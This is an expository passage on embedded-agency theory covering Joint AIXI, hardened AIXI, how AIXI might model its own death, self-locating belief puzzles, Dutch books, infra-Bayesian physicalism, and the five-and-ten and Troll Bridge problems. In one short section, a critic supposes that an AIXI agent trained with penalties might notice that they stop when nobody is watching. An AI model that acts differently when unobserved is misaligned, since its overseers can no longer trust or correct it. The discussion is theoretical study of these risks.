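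Wyeth and Hutter test whether joint AIXI can learn an environment that only copies the last action. Every action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. Ordinary AIXI can learn this environment because it is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a fixed positive weight *w*. The mixture therefore gives the true percepts a total probability of at least *w*, however long the sequence becomes. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that joint AIXI has no such minimum, because for some sequence of actions the total probability of the true percepts tends to zero.

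By the earlier theorem, on some sequences the prior's probability for the next copied symbol keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed margin. Suppose it were 0.9 at every tenth step and 1 at all the others. The total probability would be multiplied by 0.9 every ten steps and shrink towards zero, although a person would notice the copying rule almost at once. No program can generate a sequence of actions that has this effect, because the whole string would then be computable and the prior would learn it. But Joint AIXI picks its actions by maximising over an uncomputable prior, so its actions may not be computable either.

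The problem disappears in this environment if the agent normalises its prior. The universal prior is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalising divides each of them by their sum. If the prior gives 0.7 to the correct symbol and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalising raises the 0.7 to about 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with the normalised prior, the probability of the true next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. The agent therefore failed in the copying environment because its prior gave the missing probability to the string ending. If that probability had gone to the wrong percept, normalising would not have removed it.

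This positive result does not cover a furnace hall that shuts robots down on 20% of trips, because that environment is not deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments but leave the question open. They also want proof that the agent learns quickly.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result is also limited, because its proof lets an adversary choose the actions. A running Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence on which its prior fails. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

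In an aside, the paper describes another mixture, which turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging. This mixture gives every string of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns, so it could learn the copying environment. It seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, but the paper does not develop it into an agent.

Even if Joint AIXI learns in practice, it still has no grain of truth, because its hypotheses now include agents but not Joint AIXI itself. Wyeth calls the joint prior a worse theory of intelligence than ordinary AIXI, partly because it is unclear whether the agent should plan one step at a time or treat all its intended actions as evidence before taking any of them. He concedes that the critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a point.

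### An agent on the world's own tape

Joint AIXI still divides its history into actions and percepts. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, 2012) goes further by placing the agent, to varying degrees, inside the computation that runs the universe. In its most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the world is a computer with a memory tape, and the agent is a collection of bits on that tape.

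In such a world, the robot's planner, its sensor readings and the furnace would all be parts of one tape, and the same rules would update all of them. The theory would need no special rule for heat that corrupts the planner, because that would be one part of the tape changing another. A designer would have to decide which bits to write on the tape so that its later contents are good, a decision that belongs to what Wyeth calls agent theory.

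Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's definition specifies what the agent observes, what it can do and how it learns, and the proofs about AIXI rely on all three. If the agent is only a string of bits, the best string might be a planner that learns or a fixed list of motor commands that happens to suit that particular world.

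### When the world alters the agent's actions

Treating actions as inputs helps AIXI in the five-and-ten problem. AIXI compares the results of taking each bill in every environment it considers. It never becomes certain that it will leave the $10 bill, because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to its actions. But treating actions as inputs also prevents AIXI from representing a change to its own policy. If offered a new decision rule, it would calculate the consequences as if the old rule would still choose every later action.

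*Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code, so that its actions could change that code, but objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl. A commenter replies that it would be AIXItl for at least one step, but would then probably replace itself with a program that does nothing useful. The commenter adds that any agent that started without detailed information about its environment would have the same problem.

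Wyeth answers a related objection from Nate Soares, who imagined a box that holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could get all ten by breaking a code, but this takes so much computing that the agent heats up, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects the heat. Soares argued that AIXI could not understand the danger because it does not see itself as hardware. Wyeth replies that if the program approximating AIXI controls which computations it runs, it will learn that some of them produce heat, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If the program has no such control, Wyeth considers the test somewhat unfair.

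He does accept the objection when heat makes the hardware carry out actions that the agent did not choose. In a simpler case that Samuel Alexander suggested to him, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it would not learn from its past misbehaviour that it will misbehave again. It would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

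Wyeth and Hutter's solution is a modified agent that Wyeth calls *hardened AIXI*. At every step, it recalculates which actions AIXI would have chosen in the past, given the percepts it received. Suppose the robot's camera shows it turning right when AIXI would have chosen left. Ordinary AIXI finds "right" in its record of actions and learns only what happens after a right turn. Hardened AIXI works out that it chose left, so it learns that choosing left in this room can make it turn right. AIXI's hypotheses already include environments with this kind of interference, if the interference is computable. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the room, but it still has no hypothesis in which a physical process computes its choices.

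Wyeth also concedes that the theory of AIXI cannot directly deal with limited computing power. AIXI never has to decide which computations are worth running, or whether to use a calculator, so even hardened AIXI lacks computation-awareness. But Wyeth says the critics are asking for a great deal. A complete theory of embedded agency would have to include something like the best possible program for any given machine, and he thinks even an approximate version would solve AI in practice.

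### Damage to the agent's hardware

A well-known objection is that AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI can learn to predict what a sensor pointed at its memory chips will report, but will still expect to make later decisions with its memory intact, whatever happens to the chips, and so can never expect to die. If it knows something about its camera, it might even expect to see better once the anvil has knocked the lens off.

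In AIXI's environments, the probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at that step. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, for example, the agent has a 0.05 chance of dying, after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever.

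Whether an agent seeks or avoids death depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its true environment will try to avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, the agent will seek death, because death counts as zero reward and zero is now the best it can get. Normally, adding a constant to every reward or subtracting one makes no difference to what such an agent does.

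Another of their results is closer to the critic's view. The longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of the danger gets to zero, whatever the true danger is. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the hypotheses that its trips are safe and that each trip has a 10% chance of destroying it. It then puts the risk of the first trip at 5%. If it survives 20 trips, its estimate falls to about 1%, even if the true risk is 10%, because it learns only from trips it survived.

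This result applies only to actions AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues give an example in which AIXI continues to predict that an action it has not taken would probably kill it. The critic also argues that AIXI could never strongly expect its percepts to stop, because a program that matches the past and then stops is always more complex than one that matches it and continues. The example is evidence against this argument, but it does not establish that AIXI would make the same prediction about an anvil.

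The defender in the dialogue suggests training AIXI to avoid danger. Engineers could lower its reward whenever it lifts an anvil, or hold a magnet near one of its circuits so that it sees its right arm slow down. The critic replies that some dangers give no warning, and that AIXI would learn what the engineers consider deadly, which may differ from what is actually deadly. It might also notice that the penalties stop when nobody is there to give them. Small penalties would not deter it from jumping off a cliff if it thought there might be a huge reward at the bottom.

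Human beings need training and protection too. People who believed their souls were separate from their bodies still avoided most dangers, partly because injuries hurt. One commenter on Bensinger's post says his children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if their parents had not watched over them. Bensinger accepts that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually acquired one, but he doubts it ever would.

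Another commenter describes how AIXI might learn the consequences of losing part of itself. Suppose AIXI runs on machines in several cities, and the machines share their data. Whenever it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that city, so it can learn from the loss. A third person objects that AIXI could not tell a part of itself from a helpful ally. The commenter replies that AIXI should protect a completely reliable ally just as it would protect a part of itself, so the distinction may not matter. But AIXI can learn this way only by losing machines, and a robot with a single processor cannot keep learning after losing it.

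## Working out where in the world the agent is

AIXI doesn't need to work out where it is in the world, because its percepts arrive on a channel that belongs to it alone. An embedded agent has no such channel, and it can have a complete and accurate description of the world without knowing which part describes itself.

Suppose a power cut stops two robots, each in front of a closed door. They run the same program, have identical memories, and store the same perfect plan of the factory. The plan shows the furnace hall behind the first robot's door and a charging dock behind the second's. Each robot knows both facts, but neither knows what is behind its own door. A more detailed plan would not help, because neither robot could use it to work out which of the two it is.

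The same uncertainty can arise for one robot at two different times. Suppose a robot restarts at nine, when the hall is cool, and again at three, when the hall is hot. Each restart wipes its memory of the day and resets its clock. The robot has the full timetable, so it knows everything that happens that day, but it doesn't know whether it is nine or three, and so whether it is safe to drive into the hall now.

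The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) traces the philosophical argument to John Perry and David Lewis. Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, and neither knows which one he is. If they have anything left to learn, it cannot be another fact about what the world is like. Perry's example shows why self-location matters for action. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, and stopped only when he realised that he was that shopper.

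An embedded agent needs to assign a probability to each pair of a possible world and a position in it. Observation can rule out many pairs. When two positions match everything the agent perceives and remembers, it needs a rule for dividing the probability between them, and the choice of rule can change what the agent does.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning his trip home from a bar on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

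If he has to settle on one fixed action, he should continue, because he would do the same at both exits and never get home. If he can randomise, he does better. Let *p* be his chance of continuing at any exit he reaches. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

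Now he reaches an exit. With this plan he comes to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two thirds of trips, so three fifths of the exits he ever faces are first exits. He gives the first exit a probability of 3/5 and reconsiders. If he continues with probability *p* here and at any later exit, he expects

$$W(p) = \tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p)$$

The original plan now scores 1.6. Continuing with probability only 1/3 scores 1.8, so he wants to change the plan. But he has learned nothing, since he knew at the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. Drivers who continue with probability 1/3 average only 1.

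The calculation goes wrong on trips that pass both exits, because the driver reconsiders twice and each time credits the new plan with the whole result. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a program that computes the driver's choice and then offers to replace itself with a different fixed plan. A driver who reasons this way would sometimes accept if the program had computed the best plan, but never if it had computed the 4/9 plan.

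There are at least two ways to remove the conflict. One is to keep the probability of 3/5 but let the driver control only what he does now. He assumes that at the other exit he will continue with probability 2/3, or already has. If he exits now, he expects 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he expects 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if this is the first exit and gets 1 if it is the second, so overall he expects 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The options are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry defend this analysis in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and deny that there was ever a paradox. In their companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they say that the agreement between the best plan and the best action is a general phenomenon.

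The other way is to let one decision govern both exits but assign probabilities differently. Each possible trip keeps the probability it had at the bar, and the driver splits that probability evenly among the exits on the trip. Under the original plan, a third of trips end at the first exit and the rest include both, so his probability of being at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. If he recalculates these probabilities for every plan he considers, each plan is worth what it was at the bar, and he keeps the original. If he instead holds the 2/3 fixed while varying the plan, he will want to switch to continuing with probability 5/12.

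These two solutions correspond to CDT and EDT. The first driver treats his other choice as fixed, and the second treats his present choice as evidence about it. Aumann and his co-authors ridiculed the idea that a driver could control what he does at another exit. Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that only the first solution is legitimate. They replied by asking why a driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

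Piccione and Rubinstein also rejected Joseph Halpern's proposal that the driver assume he is at the first exit whenever he reconsiders. This restores the original plan, perhaps because a driver who wanted to change it would have done so at the first opportunity. But they saw no reason why he should infer something from wanting to change the plan but nothing from being content with it.

### Sleeping Beauty

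In the driver problem, the number of exits the driver reaches depends on his own plan. The Sleeping Beauty problem removes this complication by using a coin toss to decide how many times Beauty wakes. Researchers put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, use a drug to erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

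*Thirders* answer 1/3 and *halfers* answer 1/2. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability of a world *w* before she falls asleep, and let *N*(*w*) be the number of positions in it that match her experience. The two rules for a particular position *i* in *w* are

$$P_{\text{third}}(w,i) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v} P(v)\,N(v)} \qquad P_{\text{half}}(w,i) = \frac{P(w)}{N(w)}$$

Thirders give each of the three possible wakings a probability of 1/3. Halfers give the heads waking 1/2 and each tails waking 1/4. The driver's two ways of assigning probabilities follow the same two rules.

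Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in two steps. If the coin landed tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should consider them equally likely. And if someone tells her that it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. All three wakings must then be equally likely. Lewis replied that her probability for heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing relevant since Sunday. He accepted that it would rise to 2/3 if she then learned that it was Monday, which seems strange if nobody has tossed the coin yet. *Double-halfers* keep the probability at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday.

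The dispute is still active. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams, and argues that even Lewis's followers must accept that she should lower her probability for heads once she learns that she has been woken today. For example, suppose she dreams on both days however the coin lands, and while dreaming gives each combination of day and coin toss a probability of 1/4. Waking rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday. Only one of the three equally likely combinations left has heads, so her probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

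### Bets that lose for certain

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. It counts against the agent only if the agent knows how the betting works, since anyone can lose to a bookmaker who hides information. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the bookmaker can sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty and offer the same bet at every waking.

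Suppose the bet pays *h* on heads and *t* on tails, where either may be negative. On tails, Beauty faces it twice. A CDT agent considers only the bet in front of it. An EDT agent assumes it will make the same choice at the other waking, so it counts *t* twice. Combining these rules with the two sets of probabilities gives four conditions for accepting the bet. The last column shows each pairing's recommendation for a driver who has planned to continue with probability 2/3.

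| Pairing | Accepts the bet if | Certain loss possible with these bets? | Driver at an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and thirder | *h* + 2*t* > 0 | No | Has no reason to change the plan |
| EDT and halfer | *h* + 2*t* > 0 | No | Keeps the plan |
| CDT and halfer | *h* + *t* > 0 | Yes | Always continues |
| EDT and thirder | *h* + 4*t* > 0 | Yes | Continues with probability of about 0.53 |

The first two pairings are safe because *h* + 2*t* is twice the bet's expected value on Sunday. An agent that accepts only bets with a positive expected value on Sunday has a positive expected total, so it cannot lose in every case.

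A CDT halfer can accept a set of bets that loses money however the coin lands. On Sunday it accepts a bet that loses $14 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each waking it accepts a bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. In total it loses $3 on heads and $5 on tails, because tails involves two waking bets. An EDT thirder can also lose either way. It accepts a Sunday bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $14 on tails, then a bet at each waking that loses $19 on heads and wins $5 on tails, for a total loss of $4 in both cases.

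If Beauty follows Lewis's version of halfing, a bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money, whatever her decision rule, by offering a second bet once she knows it is Monday. On Sunday she accepts a bet that loses $14 on heads and wins $15 on tails. On Monday her probability for heads is 2/3, so she also accepts a single bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $18 on tails. Together, the two bets lose her $4 on heads and $3 on tails.

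So far the results favour CDT with thirding and EDT with double-halfing. But Conitzer (2017) argues in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that EDT can lose with either answer if the agent treats its choice as evidence about what it would do in different but symmetric situations.

In a simple case, Beauty always wakes twice, in two different rooms chosen at random from a white, a black and a grey one, and on the second waking she doesn't remember the first. Whenever she wakes in the white or black room, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $10 if her two rooms are white and black and loses $18 if one of them is grey. Suppose she is in the white room. Halfers and thirders agree that her other room is equally likely to be black or grey. An EDT agent reasons that if it accepts in the white room, it would also accept in the black one, so it would win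 $10 twice if the other room is black. It therefore values the bet at 1/2 × $20 − 1/2 × $18 = $1 and accepts.

Before going to sleep, the agent also accepted a bet that loses $28 if the rooms are white and black and wins $15 otherwise, which has a positive expected value because the grey room comes up two times in three. In total, it loses $8 in the first case and $3 in the others. A CDT agent would refuse the $10 bet. An EDT agent could avoid the loss only by denying that its choice in a white room is evidence about its choice in a black one, which is hard to believe if the program ignores colour.

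Some philosophers deny that these losses show bad reasoning. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer who is open to a Dutch book need not be irrational. Two-boxers defend themselves similarly in Newcomb's problem. Even if the defence is correct, an engineer would still have a robot that loses money.

Avoiding certain loss is also a low standard. Suppose two copies of a robot each choose left or right, and score 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right and 0 otherwise. A CDT agent that expects its copy to go left will go left too, whatever it believes about which copy it is. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that every game with *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something it once knew, has at least one stable solution for CDT players. A stable solution may not be the best one, as when both robots go left.

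### Predictors and imperfect copies

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, the agent cannot be sure whether it is the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from this idea. Even a CDT agent takes one box if it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000, and if it is the real agent, it gives up $1,000. The expected value of taking one box is therefore $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

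With a less reliable predictor, this becomes the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin and fills the box at random on heads, but simulates the agent on tails. The agent then makes one choice on heads and two on tails, one of them in the simulation. A halfer puts the chance of being the simulation at 1/4, and a thirder at 1/3. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Piccione and Rubinstein's work implies that when the situation depends on the agent only through exact copies of it, a thirder who follows CDT can always endorse the policy that looked best in advance.

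Other agents are rarely exact copies. Cooper and colleagues consider Dorothea, who faces a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion depends on Dorothea's chance of cooperating, just as it would if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Two decisions would involve six simulations, so Dorothea should assign a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

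This works even if no such simulations exist. Cooper and colleagues show that suitable self-locating probabilities are available whenever the other agents' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If their behaviour can jump suddenly, then in some cases no reasonable probabilities would lead CDT to the best policy. A predictor's behaviour jumps in this way if it fills the box only when the chance of one-boxing exceeds an exact threshold.

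### Joining physics to sensor data

So far, someone has told the agent which positions it might occupy. A robot learning about the world from its sensors has to find them for itself. *Naturalised induction* is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner.

A hypothesis about physics does not by itself predict sensor data. It might describe the motion of every particle in a factory, but a robot there cannot compare this with a reading of "hot" until it knows which particles make up its heat sensor and how their motion produces the reading. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency, describes a possible solution in which the agent has knowledge of its own internal states, hypotheses about the universe, and a *bridging hypothesis* that connects the two.

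Suppose the robot is certain of the physics but unsure whether its readings come from the sensor at the furnace door or the one at the charging dock. These are two bridge hypotheses, and each makes a definite prediction when combined with the physics. If the next reading is "hot", the robot can update in the usual way and conclude that it is probably at the furnace door. A good bridge hypothesis also makes the readings depend on working hardware, so if an anvil is about to crush the sensor, the physics and the bridge together predict that the readings will stop.

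AIXI has no separate bridge, so a program that simulates a whole universe must also contain instructions for finding one agent's sensor in it and printing the readings. Those instructions add to the program's length. Picking out one of twenty identical robots takes about 4.3 bits, so each position gets about a twentieth of the universe's weight, which is how a halfer would divide the probability. A true physical theory also loses weight if the agent's location is hard to describe, and a false theory may get more weight because it prints the same data with fewer instructions.

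Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good self-location. If a learner gives a hypothesis an initial weight of 1/1024, its total prediction loss over any stretch of data is at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis's. This holds even if every hypothesis is false, but as MIRI points out, the learner's estimates of hidden quantities can then be badly wrong. The learner's own position is one such quantity. A robot too small to represent the factory accurately might predict its temperature readings well and still be wrong about where it is.

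Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) tries to state the task precisely, starting from Solomonoff's theory of prediction and Hutter's theory of action. In the first problem, induction, an agent must use only its sensor data to infer a universe that contains it and computes its behaviour. In the second, interaction, the agent must learn to achieve complex goals in that universe. Soares explains why Solomonoff's and Hutter's definitions do not apply to an embedded agent, but he does not solve either problem.

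Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that bridge hypotheses are the right approach. They doubt that babies learn this way, and they note that the agent must imagine each possible world from outside before working out where it is in that world.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) replaces the question "which object am I?" with "which computations is the universe running?" The agent knows its own source code. If the universe runs that code somewhere, the code's output affects what happens there, so the agent does not need a separate rule linking it to a particular body.

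The "infra-Bayesian" part handles incomplete knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian needs one exact probability for everything, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result in the set. Suppose the delivery robot knows only that the chance of overheating in the hall is between 0.1 and 0.4. The hall's expected value is then between 6 and 9, so the robot scores it at 6 and takes the outside route, which is worth 7. A small agent can therefore leave parts of the world unspecified.

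The "physicalist" part gives a test for whether the universe runs a program. Each hypothesis describes which combinations of physical facts and program outputs are possible. Roughly, the universe runs a program on some input if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output on that input been different. Suppose the robot's planner outputs "turn back" when the sensor reads "hot", and the wheels reverse. With a different output, the wheels would have moved differently, so the factory is running the planner on that input. A printed copy of the planner's code in a drawer would look the same whatever the output was, so the printout is not running the planner.

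The agent's goals also refer to computations. It scores a possible universe based on which programs run there and what they output, and it chooses the policy that does best assuming its own code follows that policy. If twenty robots run the code, the policy affects all twenty, so the agent does not have to decide which of them it is.

The best-known difficulty is a condition called *monotonicity*, which limits the original theory to goals for which running more computations never makes things worse. An agent built on the theory can prefer one experience to another, but it cannot prefer that a program producing extreme suffering had never run, a preference many people would want an AI to have. The theory is also far from a practical program, because its test ranges over the possible outputs of all programs. The test also depends on a sound treatment of logical counterfactuals, because it involves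 what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output.

### Choosing the policy instead

A simpler response, the updateless approach, is to choose a plan in advance without asking where the agent is. At the bar, the driver can find the best plan without assigning a probability to being at the first exit. Beauty can decide on Sunday to accept a waking bet if *h* + 2*t* is positive, without being a halfer or a thirder. The two robots at their doors can likewise follow whatever shared policy has the best expected total. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, but they still called commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

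Not everyone agreed. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, equally likely to come first, with no planning stage. His game has a solution that matches the best plan, but Piccione and Rubinstein point out that it has another in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. That solution has an expected payoff of 2, which no single driver can achieve, so they doubt that Gilboa's game is the same problem. They also mention arguments by Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman that a driver might reasonably depart from the best advance plan.

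Even if the policy view is right about action, it doesn't settle how to add up results across copies or times. Suppose Beauty must write down a probability for heads whenever she wakes, and pays a fine equal to the square of her error. Her best policy is to write 1/3 if she pays at every waking, and 1/2 if she pays only once per experiment. The policy view gives a clear answer in both cases, but only after someone specifies which fine applies. For a robot with many copies, this means deciding whether an outcome that affects two copies matters twice as much as one that affects a single copy. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the things a finished theory should clarify, along with the idea that some apparent probabilities may really measure how much an agent cares about each possible world.

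The policy view also has to specify the standpoint from which the agent chooses its policy. Cooper and colleagues note that if a predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent planning at any time after birth would still take both boxes, because its plan comes too late to affect the prediction. An EDT agent planning at the same time would take one. Choosing earlier therefore does not by itself settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

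Benson-Tilsen also finds it unclear how an agent could set aside mathematical facts that it has worked out since making the plan.

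## Asking what would follow from an action the agent will not take

An agent that chooses its policy in advance still has to compare policies, and a deterministic agent will follow only one of them. Its program and inputs determine its output, just as 6288 and 1048 determine their sum. To ask what would happen under another policy, the agent needs a logical counterfactual, which supposes something that could never have been true. Philosophers call this a *counterpossible*.

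Classical logic does not help, because every statement follows from a contradiction (the *principle of explosion*). Every answer to "what if 6288 + 1048 were 7337?" is therefore equally valid, yet people seem able to tell good answers from bad ones. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of asking how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP. Roughly, P equalling NP would mean that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The answer would still seem right even if someone proved that P and NP differ.

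### The five-and-ten problem

A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one. The agent is a program *A* with access to its own source code and that of the world *U*, which pays $5 if *A* outputs 5 and $10 if *A* outputs 10. The agent chooses by looking for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

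*A* works down a fixed list of pairs (*x*, *y*). For each pair, it checks whether arithmetic proves

$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

The agent stops at the first pair (*x*, *y*) that has a proof, and takes the $5 if *x* is larger than *y* and the $10 otherwise. Suppose it has unlimited time for each check and the list begins with (5, 0). Let *S* be the statement for that pair, "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

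1. Suppose arithmetic proves *S*.
2. Then *A* finds the proof at the first pair on its list. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
4. *A* does not take the $10. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the second half of *S* is true too. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.
5. Therefore, if arithmetic proves *S*, then *S* is true.
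6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves *S*.
7. *A* finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every statement the agent proved is true, but "If I take 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent acted on it and did not take the $10.

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. With □*S* for "arithmetic proves *S*" and ⊢ for "proves", it reads

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box S \rightarrow S, \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash S$$

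The formula □*S* → *S* means that if arithmetic proves *S*, then *S* is true. According to the theorem, arithmetic can prove this formula only for statements *S* that it can also prove. Lines 1 to 5 use only the source code of *A* and *U*, so the same argument can be carried out within arithmetic. Arithmetic therefore proves □*S* → *S* and, by the theorem, it also proves *S*.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence *L* that means "if arithmetic proves *L*, then *S*". Suppose arithmetic proves *L*. It can then prove that it proves *L*, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of *S*, and since □*S* → *S*, *S* is true. So if arithmetic proves *L*, then *S*. That is what *L* means, so arithmetic has proved *L*, and *S* follows.

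The agent's mistake depends on the order of its list. If the list began with (5, 10), *A* would find a short proof by reading the code of *U*, and would take the $10. It would probably also take the $10 if it tried short proofs first in a world this simple. In a complicated world, the designer may not know which proof the agent will find first.

### Acting against a proof

The usual fix is a rule that the agent applies before its search. If arithmetic proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it at once. Researchers call this playing chicken with the proof system.

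The rule removes the bad proof. *S* implies that taking the $10 pays nothing, but the code of *U* implies that it pays $10. Both can be true only if *A* does not take the $10, so a proof of *S* would yield a proof that *A* does not take it. The rule would then make *A* take it, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, it does not prove *S*. The argument above now fails at line 2, because *A* might respond to a proof of *S* by taking the $10.

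If arithmetic is consistent, the agent never has to carry out its threat. But the rule works by preventing the agent from proving what it will do, which is awkward for an agent that should also be able to predict its own actions.

Sam Eisenstat's *Troll Bridge* problem, which Demski has written about, shows a worse consequence. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. Hardly anyone thinks arithmetic is inconsistent, so the agent should cross. Suppose the agent is programmed to cross if arithmetic proves that it will not cross; otherwise to stay if arithmetic proves that crossing leads to −10; and otherwise to cross. Let *T* be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

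1. Suppose arithmetic proves *T*, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. Because of the proof of *T*, only the chicken rule can have made it cross. So arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross.
3. Arithmetic can also follow the agent's program and prove that it does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if arithmetic proves *T*, then *T* is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves *T*.
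6. The agent finds the proof and stays where it is.

The agent gives up 10 because it has proved that it would cross only if arithmetic were broken. Crossing would be evidence of a fault but would not cause it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar mistake in EDT. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset because of the damage, so it may rate the best action below the poor one.

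Troll Bridge is fair in the sense defined earlier, because every agent that crosses gets the same result. Replacing the chicken rule with random exploration does not protect the agent from trolls either. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. An agent that expects −10 from crossing crosses only as an experiment, so each crossing confirms its belief. This second problem is not fair, however, because the result depends on why the agent crossed.

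### Six proposals and one pair of robots

Suppose two robots run the same program, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT robot that assigns probability *p* to its twin cooperating expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. All the proposals below can lead the robots to cooperate, but they differ in how they handle the supposition that a robot takes a given action and in what the designer must provide.

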